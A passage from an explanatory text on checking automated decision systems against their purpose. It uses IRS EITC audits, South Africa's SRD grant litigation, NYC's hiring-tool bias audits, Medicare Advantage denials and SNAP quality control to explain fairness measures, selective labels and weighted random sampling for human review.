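If the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same b, this formula attributes some of Black taxpayers' audits to the other group and understates the gap. The second estimate is the slope of a regression of a on b. It overstates the gap if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher b are audited more often. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom the researchers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

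On this basis, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall rate was about 0.5%. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for low- and middle-income workers that the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. It selected most of these claimants' audits automatically, without using race, and the gap remained among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

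The main program for selecting EITC returns aimed to detect overclaimed credits. People can also underreport tax by hiding income, so Elzayn and colleagues simulated audit selection for both targets on randomly audited returns, where they knew the true amounts. For each target, they ranked returns by the true amount, which no tax authority could know in advance, and then by a model's prediction. They kept the share of EITC claimants audited at its actual level of 1.45%.

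| Target in the simulation | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

By the researchers' lower estimate of the gap, the IRS actually audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others, close to the result of the simulation that predicts overclaimed credits. Changing the target reversed the gap because the two targets pick out different mistakes. Of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 80% wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, an error more common on Black taxpayers' returns. Of those with the most underreported tax, 86% understated business income.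 There is no limit to the income people can hide, unlike the credit they can overclaim, and those who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

The target explains only part of the gap. In a simulation with perfect knowledge of who overclaimed credits, the gap was 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in reality, so errors in the IRS's predictions may have widened the real gap. Switching to the new target also raised simulated audit costs nearly tenfold, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax detected was worth far more than the added cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer people at first.

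In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) reported that its own research had validated the general findings and that it had made initial changes to how it selects EITC cases. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that the IRS had yet to define its process for reducing the disparity. The IRS had developed and tested two new selection models and cut the number of EITC audits, but TIGTA noted that the agency did not yet have results.

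### Bank deposits in place of income

A South African court compared an automated system with the purpose of the law behind it. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who lost their livelihoods in the pandemic, and later opened it to anyone aged 18 to 59 with "insufficient means". The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month. Under the regulations, applicants had insufficient means if their income and financial support did not exceed R624 a month.

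The South African Social Security Agency checked this automatically. It searched government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population records for signs that an applicant had other support, and it asked banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month. If deposits exceeded R624, it refused the grant. The check did not consider why the money was there. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf. The target variable was a month's deposits, and even an accurate deposit figure can be misleading about whether someone can afford food.

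The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025, the High Court ruled for them in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge accepted that a large public scheme needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments. But safeguards must serve the law's purpose of helping people who can't support themselves, and the judge found that the government was using these to save money by keeping eligible people out. The government itself estimated that about 18.3 million people qualified, but it had budgeted for 10.5 million.

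The court declared the database and the bank checks unconstitutional. It defined income as money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as other regular money that benefits them and that they have a legal right to receive. Occasional gifts and loans no longer counted. The court also struck down the rule that people could apply only online. Twala criticised the government for relying on databases that both sides accepted were unreliable.

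The government denied any hidden aim. The National Treasury argued that no other method could prove people's means as reliably, and that anyone wrongly refused could appeal. But the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, so someone refused because of a loan could not produce the loan agreement. The government conceded that this was too narrow. When the case reached the Supreme Court of Appeal, the applicants cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). A high rejection rate would be expected even if many refusals were wrong, because an appeal without new evidence mostly repeats the original check.

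It is harder to tell how many people the bank check excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the rules changed, but the government also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350 that month. It raised the threshold to R624 only after another lawsuit.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November and that about 8 million people were receiving the grant. Damons also covered the hearing, where the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That is a serious argument about how generous the grant should be, but it doesn't justify counting a loan as income. A government that can afford fewer grants could openly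 propose a lower threshold.

### Writing the review standard

A review standard turns the purpose into something reviewers can apply to a file. It can start with the question each reviewer has to answer, such as "Was this person entitled to the money?", which has an answer that doesn't depend on the score. Asking "Was this flag reasonable?" instead would encourage reviewers to defend the system, since a flag can be reasonable and still wrong.

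They then have to specify what evidence counts. The South African case suggests that reviewers should find out what a payment was for before calling it income, and that the person affected should be able to add evidence. The IRS's postal audits suggest that a failure to reply shouldn't count as proof of a wrongful claim. Reviewers also need a way to record that they can't tell, or they will have to guess.

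The standard should name both kinds of error and put a cost on each, because the costs determine the decision rule. Suppose that a missed case costs the benefits office £900 in money it can't recover, and a wrong flag costs £100 in staff time and delay to the claimant. If p is the chance that a claim is wrongful, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × £900 > (1 − p) × £100

which means when p is above 10%. The office's 5,000 flags then save £720,000 on the 800 wrongful claims and cost £420,000 in wrong flags. But if three weeks without money does £300 worth of harm to a claimant, the cut-off rises to 25%, and the wrong flags cost £1.26 million. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is their accuracy. The office has to decide how much a claimant's hardship matters, and if it writes nothing down, whoever sets the threshold makes that decision for it.

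The remaining parts are the tolerances, which the ICO's toolkit also asks for, and the rules for changing the standard. A draft for the benefits office might read:

1. *Purpose.* The office pays every entitled applicant the correct amount within 15 working days and pays nobody who isn't entitled. The benefit law defines entitlement, and a shortage of money in the office's budget does not change it.
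2. *Question.* What was this applicant entitled to on the date of the decision? The reviewer records that the office paid the right amount, too much or too little, or that the evidence doesn't settle it.
3. *Evidence.* Reviewers may use the application, supporting documents, official records that they have checked are up to date, and anything the applicant adds. A score, a flag or an unanswered letter is not evidence of a wrongful claim.
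4. *Errors.* The office counts wrongful refusals and underpayments, payments to people who aren't entitled, and delays from wrong flags. It publishes the cost it assigns to each.
5. *Tolerances.* At most one refusal in 200 is wrong, and at most 1.5% of unflagged claims are wrongful. Wrong flags do not delay one group's applications more than one and a half times as often as another's, unless the board accepts a written reason.
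6. *Changes.* Only the board can change the standard, after consulting claimants' representatives. The team that runs the system can propose changes but cannot approve them. Each version has a date and applies only to later decisions.

The office in the example would meet one of these tolerances and exceed another. Its 1,200 missed cases are about 1.3% of unflagged claims, which is within the limit, although the office can't see these cases. But wrong flags delay 9% of group B's applications (1,800 out of 20,000) and 3% of group A's (2,400 out of 80,000). The office could have calculated these delay rates from the start, but it had no reason to while it measured success by wrongful claims found, because that measure leaves out its duty to pay people who are entitled.

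### Disputed and shifting purposes

Critics may object that real purposes are too vague or disputed to check outputs against. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that tax audits also serve to deter evasion, and that policymakers may want to spare honest taxpayers or spread audits fairly across incomes. Even the simple aim of raising revenue might lead an agency to move auditors away from low-income EITC claimants altogether, whatever target it used to choose among them. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) found that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, against $5 for people with below-median incomes.

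Reviewers can settle many cases without fully defining the purpose. The South African Treasury defended counting large gifts and loans, which is at least arguable, but money an applicant is holding for a neighbour is not support on any sensible reading. Where people disagree about the purpose, an institution can judge the same sample of files under each version and see how much the choice matters, much as the tax researchers did with their two targets. Reviewers can't decide whether catching more unpaid tax is worth a more expensive audit, but they can explain the effects of each option to the people who do.

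A more serious objection is that institutions can restate a purpose to fit their results. The Treasury told the High Court that the people who passed the bank check would clearly be "the neediest", but the regulations offered the grant to everyone below the threshold. Under the Treasury's description, almost any refusal could count as a success. Dated versions of the purpose and outside approval make it harder to do this unnoticed, especially if the office keeps reporting results under the old version for a year after any change. Setting the purpose in statute also helps, because an agency can't amend a statute by itself.

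None of this protects people if the first version of the standard is too narrow. An office under pressure to cut spending could write a standard that counts only overpayments, and its reviewers could follow it faithfully for years. Someone outside the office would then have to challenge the standard, which can be slow. The South African applicants went to court in July 2023 and were still waiting for the appeal judgment more than three years later.

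## What a one-off fairness test shows and what it misses

The benefits office's draft standard limits how much groups may differ in how often wrong flags delay their applications. A one-off fairness test compares groups in this way. An analyst can run one in an afternoon, and it may reveal a serious problem. But some of the most common measures depend on outcomes the office doesn't have, and a spreadsheet will still produce a figure when those outcomes are missing.

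### The usual measures

A fairness test usually calculates some of these figures for each group. The benefits office's true figures are:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Outcomes it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged files ÷ applications | 3,000/80,000 = 3.75% | 2,000/20,000 = 10% | None |
| Hit rate | confirmed wrongful claims ÷ flagged files | 600/3,000 = 20% | 200/2,000 = 10% | Flagged files |
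| Wrong-flag rate | wrong flags ÷ all rightful claims | 2,400/78,400 = 3.1% | 1,800/19,600 = 9.2% | All files |
| Share found | confirmed wrongful claims ÷ all wrongful claims | 600/1,600 = 37.5% | 200/400 = 50% | All files |

The office can calculate only the flag rates and hit rates, since the other two measures require outcomes for the unflagged files.

An analyst might fill the gap by counting unexamined files as clean. The wrong-flag rates are then 3.0% and 9.1%, which is close to the truth because wrongful claims are so rare that counting the 1,200 missed ones as rightful barely changes the total of rightful claims. But the shares of wrongful claims found are badly wrong. The office appears to have found all 600 in group A and all 200 in group B, so it looks perfectly effective and perfectly fair. On the evidence it has, its share found in group A could be anything from 100% down to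 0.8%, the figure if all 77,000 unflagged claims were wrongful.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that lenders face the same problem. Suppose a bank wants to accept the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group. If it looks only at the applicants it accepted, that share is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero. The paper also simulated lending to applicants with credit scores from 1 to 10. Three learning algorithms were set to keep the gap below 5 percentage points but could measure it only among accepted applicants. Their true gaps averaged 30 to 41 points, compared with 38 for an algorithm with no fairness goal. The paper's own method, which predicts the missing outcomes and accepts some riskier applicants to improve those predictions, reduced the gap to 3 points but earned less money.

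Flag rates avoid this problem. So does the field's best-known rule of thumb, the American four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally took a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the tool just passes.

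The result depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Being selected for a job is good for the applicant, and the nearest equivalent in the benefits office is payment without examination. The office pays 96.25% of group A and 90% of group B this way, a ratio of 0.94, which passes easily. But it flags 3.75% of group A and 10% of group B, a ratio of 0.375. When the bad outcome is rare, a rule that compares rates of the good outcome can miss a large difference in how often each group gets the bad one.

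The measures can also conflict with each other. If r is a group's true rate of wrongful claims and h its hit rate, then

wrong-flag rate = r/(1 − r) × share found × (1 − h)/h

Suppose r, the true rate of wrongful claims, is 2% in one group and 4% in another, and the system has a hit rate of 20% and finds 40% of wrongful claims in both. The wrong-flag rates are then 3.3% and 6.7%. Honest people in the second group are about twice as likely to have their payments delayed, even though the other two measures are equal. Adjusting the software cannot remove this conflict while the true rates differ, unless its predictions are perfect or it does equally badly for everyone. The office has to decide which measure matters most for its purpose.

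### Why equal hit rates do not prove equal treatment

Group B's hit rate is half of group A's. Economists have a standard way to interpret such a gap, called the outcome test. It takes a low hit rate as a sign of harsher treatment and equal hit rates as a sign of equal treatment, though either inference can be wrong. The reasoning is that if officials need less evidence to examine someone from group B, they will open more files on honest people in that group, and a smaller share of their examinations will confirm wrongdoing. The test is attractive because it requires outcomes only for flagged cases.

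Take two other groups, C and D, with 600 claimants each, and suppose we know the chance that each claim is wrongful:

| Chance that the claim is wrongful | Claims in group C | Claims in group D |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 300 | 200 |
| 30% | 100 | 200 |

If the office flags every claim with a chance of at least 10%, it flags 400 in each group. It can expect to confirm 60 in group C (15%) and 80 in group D (20%). By the outcome test, the office would seem to be harder on group C, although it used the same threshold for everyone.

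Suppose the office lowers the threshold to 5% for group D alone. It flags all 600 of that group's claims and confirms 90 of them, or 15%, the same rate as in group C. The office would pass the outcome test, even though it is examining 200 people in group D on evidence that it would have ignored in group C.

Statisticians call this infra-marginality. Unequal treatment shows up at the margin, in borderline cases, but the hit rate also averages in cases far above the threshold. Group D has more of those, and they raise its hit rate enough to hide the extra examinations.

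A better test compares hit rates among files that only just crossed the threshold. An office that uses numerical scores can do this more easily than a police force whose officers rely on their judgement, if it has enough borderline files. In the benefits office, hit rates of 20% for group A and 10% for group B are a good reason to look at the borderline files. If group B's hit rate is also lower there, the same score represents a lower risk in group B than in group A.

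### Making a model fair on selected data

A developer who finds a gap may try to remove it by giving each group its own threshold. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that this can fail when earlier decisions determined which cases are in the data. They focus on two goals. *Equal opportunity* means that people who deserve the favourable decision get it equally often in every group, which in the benefits office would mean equal wrong-flag rates. *Equalised odds* also requires that people who don't deserve it get it equally often in every group, so the office would also need equal shares found.

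Imagine a bank with 1,000 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. In the past, it lent to all 1,000 in the group it favoured, but only to the 500 with the highest credit scores in the other. Its developers now choose a threshold for each group that accepts 80% of the creditworthy borrowers on record, which is 800 people in the favoured group and 400 in the other. A fairness test on the bank's records would give 80% for both groups, even though those 400 are only 40% of the people in the second group who would repay.

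Kallus and Zhou call the gap that remains *residual unfairness*. In this example, it harms the same group the bank used to turn away. Borrowers from that group needed unusually good scores to get into the records, so a threshold based on those records is too strict for the rest of the group.

The researchers also trained a model on New York's stop-and-frisk records to predict who would be carrying a weapon. They adjusted it for equal opportunity, then estimated its effect on the whole city by reweighting the records to match the population by race and police precinct.

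| Innocent people the model wrongly targets | In the stop records | In the city's population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Equalised odds narrowed the gaps but did not close them. The rate was 14% for every group in the records, but an estimated 15% for white people and 22% for white Hispanic people in the city. These estimates are rough because they assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people officers never stopped resemble those they did stop, even in the officers' recorded reasons for suspicion, which seems unlikely.

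Rambachan and Roth's proof that selection can reverse officials' prejudices doesn't contradict this, because the reversal depends on information that officers used but didn't record, which distorts the model's predictions of risk. In their main interpretation, Kallus and Zhou assume that no such information affected selection, so the predictions are sound and the error enters when developers choose the thresholds. A real system could have both problems, and its records might not be enough to tell which was larger.

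An institution that tests a model before adopting it may have a further difficulty, because the people in the data can differ from the people the model will be used on. For example, a hospital may be considering a diagnostic tool built from another hospital's records, where doctors tested only some of the patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate the tool's error at the new hospital. A simple version of the idea gives each tested patient at the old hospital a weight:

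(frequency of similar patients at the new hospital ÷ their frequency at the old one) × (1 ÷ share of similar patients whom the old hospital tested)

If a type of patient is twice as common at the new hospital as at the old one, and the old one tested a quarter of those patients, each tested patient of that type counts eight times. Ulichney and Coston develop a more robust estimator. In their experiments, it came closer to the true error than methods that corrected only for the different mix of patients or only for the missing tests.

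Like other corrections for selective labels, the method assumes that testing depended only on recorded features and that every type of patient had some chance of being tested. The second assumption fails at the benefits office, so the office would have nothing to reweight. The method also assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same risk at both hospitals. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the available data can't directly test this assumption or the first.

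### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a fairness test for some hiring software. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

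The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, this is the share of the group that it selects. If the tool scores candidates, it is the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get an *impact ratio*. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

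The audit doesn't need data on outcomes, so selective labels don't affect it. For the same reason, it can't show whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well. Using the median can also be misleading. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

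Missing data creates another problem, because auditors calculate the ratios only for people whose sex or race they know. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 83% of them lacked this information for some applicants. Some audits had far more applicants of unknown sex or race than of known. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

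selected/(applied + x) and (selected + x)/(applied + x)

In the earlier example, where a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The women's rate could be anything from 27% to 60%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio is between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same method to the published audits and found that 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8. The 70% figure is close to a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. But even if they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

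An audit may also include none of the employer's own decisions, because the law lets auditors pool data from different employers that use the same tool. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Some auditors have generated the scores at random. Random scores will show little difference between large groups regardless of how the tool works.

Employers are supposed to commission a new audit every year. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report. The reports often omitted the tool's version number, so readers couldn't tell whether the ratios had changed because the software had changed. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

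It is hard to say how many employers comply. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public register of audits, so they searched for hundreds of hours and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only 13 audit reports. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet any of these conditions. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't need one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

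The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely in response to complaints. In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit that called this enforcement "ineffective". A briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), summarises the findings. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department.

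Even with a working hotline, complaints would probably reveal little about bias, because rejected candidates rarely know how a tool treated everyone else. Checking published audits more carefully would help, but it can't identify employers that should have published one and didn't. The department's knowledge of employers is subject to the same selection bias as the benefits office's knowledge of claimants.

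Enforcement may now become stricter. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and money, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among the department's targets and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

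Federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has approved a final rule withdrawing the 1978 guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports that the vote was 2–1 on 8 December and that employers can still be liable under civil rights law for practices with a discriminatory effect. The commission also voted that day to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). New York's audits take their categories from those company reports, so the city may have to define its own.

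### Testing compared with ongoing review

A fairness test can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, which a review of finished decisions can't do. If the benefits office had run its system on the previous year's applications before launch, an analyst would probably have seen that it flagged group B 2.7 times as often as group A. Managers could have asked why before any claimant had to wait for money. The test wouldn't have required reviewers or newly opened files, and managers could have compared the system with a rival supplier's on the same applications. Even New York's flawed audits revealed disparities. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they studied.

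The office could repeat the test every month at little cost, although chance alone would eventually produce some alarming gaps. Repeating it would still not show whether the people the office paid were entitled to the money. A test based on a bad target variable can also make a harmful system look fair, as it would have with the health-care algorithm that predicted costs.

| | One-off fairness test | Ongoing human review against the purpose |
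|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the system's results differ between groups? | Did people get what they were entitled to, and who suffered from the errors? |
| Population | The cases in one dataset, which earlier decisions may have selected | Current cases, including a random control sample of unflagged ones |
| Source of truth | Recorded outcomes, or none if the test compares only flag rates | Independent reviewers' judgements, based on evidence and a written standard |
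| Timing | Once, ideally before launch | Repeatedly, for as long as the system runs |
| Who can act | Managers who receive the results, if they choose to | Reviewers and managers with the power to correct the system and individual decisions |

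## Sampling decisions for human review

The benefits office can estimate what is in its 95,000 unopened files by reviewing a random sample of them. Sampling works when a second look at a file can reveal the correct decision, as it usually can for eligibility, tax or fraud. It doesn't work for loan refusals, because a reviewer can't find out whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Real reviewers make mistakes, but assuming they judge every file correctly keeps the arithmetic simple.

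### Why appeals are not a random sample

Most offices already have cases that someone has reviewed a second time, such as flagged files, complaints and appeals. Flagged files include none of the cases the system missed, and complaints reveal few of them. Appeals seem more useful because each one ends in a ruling on whether to uphold the refusal, but applicants choose which refusals to appeal, and they probably choose the ones they expect to overturn.

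American health insurance shows how much this matters. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, lets members get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. These insurers require advance approval, called prior authorisation, for some treatments. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed.

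KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a lower overturn rate for 2025, 67%. That figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, so it isn't directly comparable. The insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the 2024 figure is still the latest for the share appealed.

Only 11.5% of denials in 2024 were appealed, so the 80.7% of those that were overturned don't establish that insurers get most of their denials wrong. The overturned denials were 9.3% of all denials (11.5% × 80.7%). Even if every one of them was a mistake, the true error rate could be anything from 9.3%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong. Some overturned denials may not have been mistakes when the insurer made them because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked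 a document that the doctor supplied later.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicare, took a random sample instead. Its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examines 250 of the prior-authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and, where necessary, doctors checked the eligible cases against Medicare's rules. The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met the rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved them.

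In the same year, people appealed only 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those, so overturned appeals made up roughly 6% of all denials. If the inspector general's 13% holds for the whole year, around half of the wrong denials, and possibly more, were never overturned on appeal.

The sample also revealed that an insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider look as if it had no contract with the insurer. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then reported that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests. The sampled claim was for $108, which many providers might not think worth an appeal.

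A newer investigation relies on appeals. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of those. The inspector general is rightly worried about the denials that nobody appealed, but finding out how many of them were wrong would take a random sample.

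### How many files to open

To draw a random sample, the office needs a complete list of the decisions it wants to know about, which statisticians call a sampling frame. If the list has 95,000 unflagged files, the office could take every 95th one, starting from a random number between 1 and 95, to get a sample of 1,000.

Since 1,200 of the 95,000 claims are wrongful, reviewers can expect to find about 13 in the sample. Each sampled file stands for 95, so the estimate should be near 1,200, but chance will push it up or down. Let N be the number of files on the list, n the number in the sample, and p the share that are wrongful. About 95% of samples give an estimate that differs from the truth by no more than

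1.96 × N × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the margin of error is about 660 cases, so a typical sample would let the office say with 95% confidence that it missed between roughly 540 and 1,860 cases. The formula is approximate when the count is as low as 13, and methods designed for small counts give a somewhat higher range. The range is wide, but before opening any of these files the office couldn't rule out any number from 0 to 95,000.

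The margin is still too wide to test the office's draft standard, which allows wrongful claims in up to 1.5% of unflagged files, or 1,425 claims. Halving the margin takes four times as many files. The office would have to open about 8,000 files to shrink the margin to the gap between its true rate of 1.26% and the 1.5% limit. The length of the list matters much less, since a sample of 1,000 files estimates the rate almost as precisely for a list of 95 million as for one of 95,000.

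Refused claims need a separate sample. Suppose again that officials cancel 1,500 claims, including 700 from entitled people who didn't answer a letter. None of these people appear among the unflagged files. If reviewers contacted 100 of the 1,500 at random, they could expect to find about 47 whom the office should have paid.

A simple random sample may also contain too few people from a small group. Only about 189 of the 1,000 unflagged files would come from group B, and about 2 of those would be wrongful claims. About one sample in eight would contain no wrongful claims from group B, and the office might conclude that it misses none in that group.

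A stratified sample avoids this. The office divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It can then oversample group B by taking a larger share of its files:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged files | 77,000 | 18,000 |
| Files sampled | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 154 | 1 in 36 |
| Wrongful claims expected in the sample | 6.5 | 5.6 |
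| Missed cases this implies | 1,000 | 200 |
| Margin at 95% confidence | ±760 | ±165 |

The margin for group B would have been about ±270 in the simple random sample, more than the 200 cases the office is trying to count. Oversampling group B means the office opens fewer files from group A, where most of the missed cases are, so the margin for the two groups together rises from ±660 to ±780.

The inspector general faced a similar choice with the Medicare insurers, which issued about 13 times as many payment denials as prior-authorisation denials. A simple random sample of 500 would have included only about 35 prior-authorisation denials. The office instead drew 250 of each kind, which let it estimate an error rate for each.

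### Weighting the results

Once some files have a better chance of selection than others, the office can't just add up what reviewers find. Each sampled file has to count as 1 divided by its chance of selection, known as its inclusion probability. A file from group A had a chance of 1/154, so it counts as 154 files, and a file from group B counts as 36. If y is 1 for a wrongful claim and 0 for a rightful one, and π is the inclusion probability, then

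estimated number of wrongful claims = sum of y/π over all the sampled files

If reviewers found 7 wrongful claims in group A and 5 in group B, the office would estimate 7 × 154 + 5 × 36 = 1,258 missed cases.

Statistical corrections for selective labels often use similar weights, but analysts have to infer each file's chance of selection from old records. Here the office sets the chances itself, so it knows them exactly and can give every file some chance of being selected.

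Leaving out the weights can reverse the conclusion about the whole system. Suppose the office samples 500 flagged and 500 unflagged files, which is a sensible way to compare the two groups. Reviewers can expect to find 80 wrongful claims among the flagged files and about 6 among the unflagged ones. An analyst who ignores the weights would calculate an overall rate of 8.6%. The system's hit rate of 16% is only 1.85 times as high, so the system would seem barely worth having.

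A flagged file had a 1 in 10 chance of selection and an unflagged file only 1 in 190. Weighting each sampled file by the inverse of its chance of selection gives an estimate of 800 wrongful claims among flagged files and about 1,200 among the rest. Together these make up 2% of all applications, which is one-eighth of the hit rate.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims as a share of all files | 8.6% | 2% |
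| Hit rate divided by that share | 1.85 | 8 |
| Share of wrongful claims the system flagged | 93% | 40% |

The unweighted figures err in different directions. They make the system look poor at picking out wrongful claims but also make it look as if it misses hardly any, so a supplier and a critic could each quote the same sample to support their case.

Large weights also make an estimate unstable. If the 500 unflagged files happened to include one more wrongful claim, the estimated number of missed cases would rise by 190.

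### Food assistance and unemployment insurance

Some American benefit programmes have sampled both payments and refusals for decades, and the method is the same whether an official or a computer made the decision. States decide who receives benefits from the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest source of food aid. A federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose*, requires each state to review a sample of households that receive benefits and another of households whose benefits it denied, suspended or terminated.

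eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires every household on the list to have an equal or known chance of selection. A state with at least 60,000 participating households normally reviews 2,400 of them a year, and one with at least 5,000 refusals or terminations a month reviews 800 of those. A state may review fewer (1,020 and 680, respectively) if it agrees in advance not to use the sample size to challenge the resulting error rate. If 17% of a large state's refusals were wrong, a simple random sample of 800 would estimate that rate to within about 2.6 percentage points.

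States draw cases every month and may not substitute one household for another. If reviewers could swap a household that never answers the phone for one that does, they would gradually fill the sample with people who are easy to reach. But the lists that states draw from leave out households under investigation for deliberate violations, and the list of refusals also omits people who withdrew their application before the state decided. Someone who gave up because the forms were too difficult would not appear in either sample.

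*SNAP Quality Control*, a page from the U.S. Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service, explains that states review about 50,000 cases a year by checking records and interviewing households. Federal staff then review about half of them again. States must correct the overpayments and underpayments they find.

The results are less clear for refusals than for payments. USDA (2026) reported a payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. The latest national error rate for refusals is 43.81%, in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), but this includes late notices, unclear letters and other procedural faults as well as wrong decisions. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a breakdown for the previous year, when the rate was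 44.5% and the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases.

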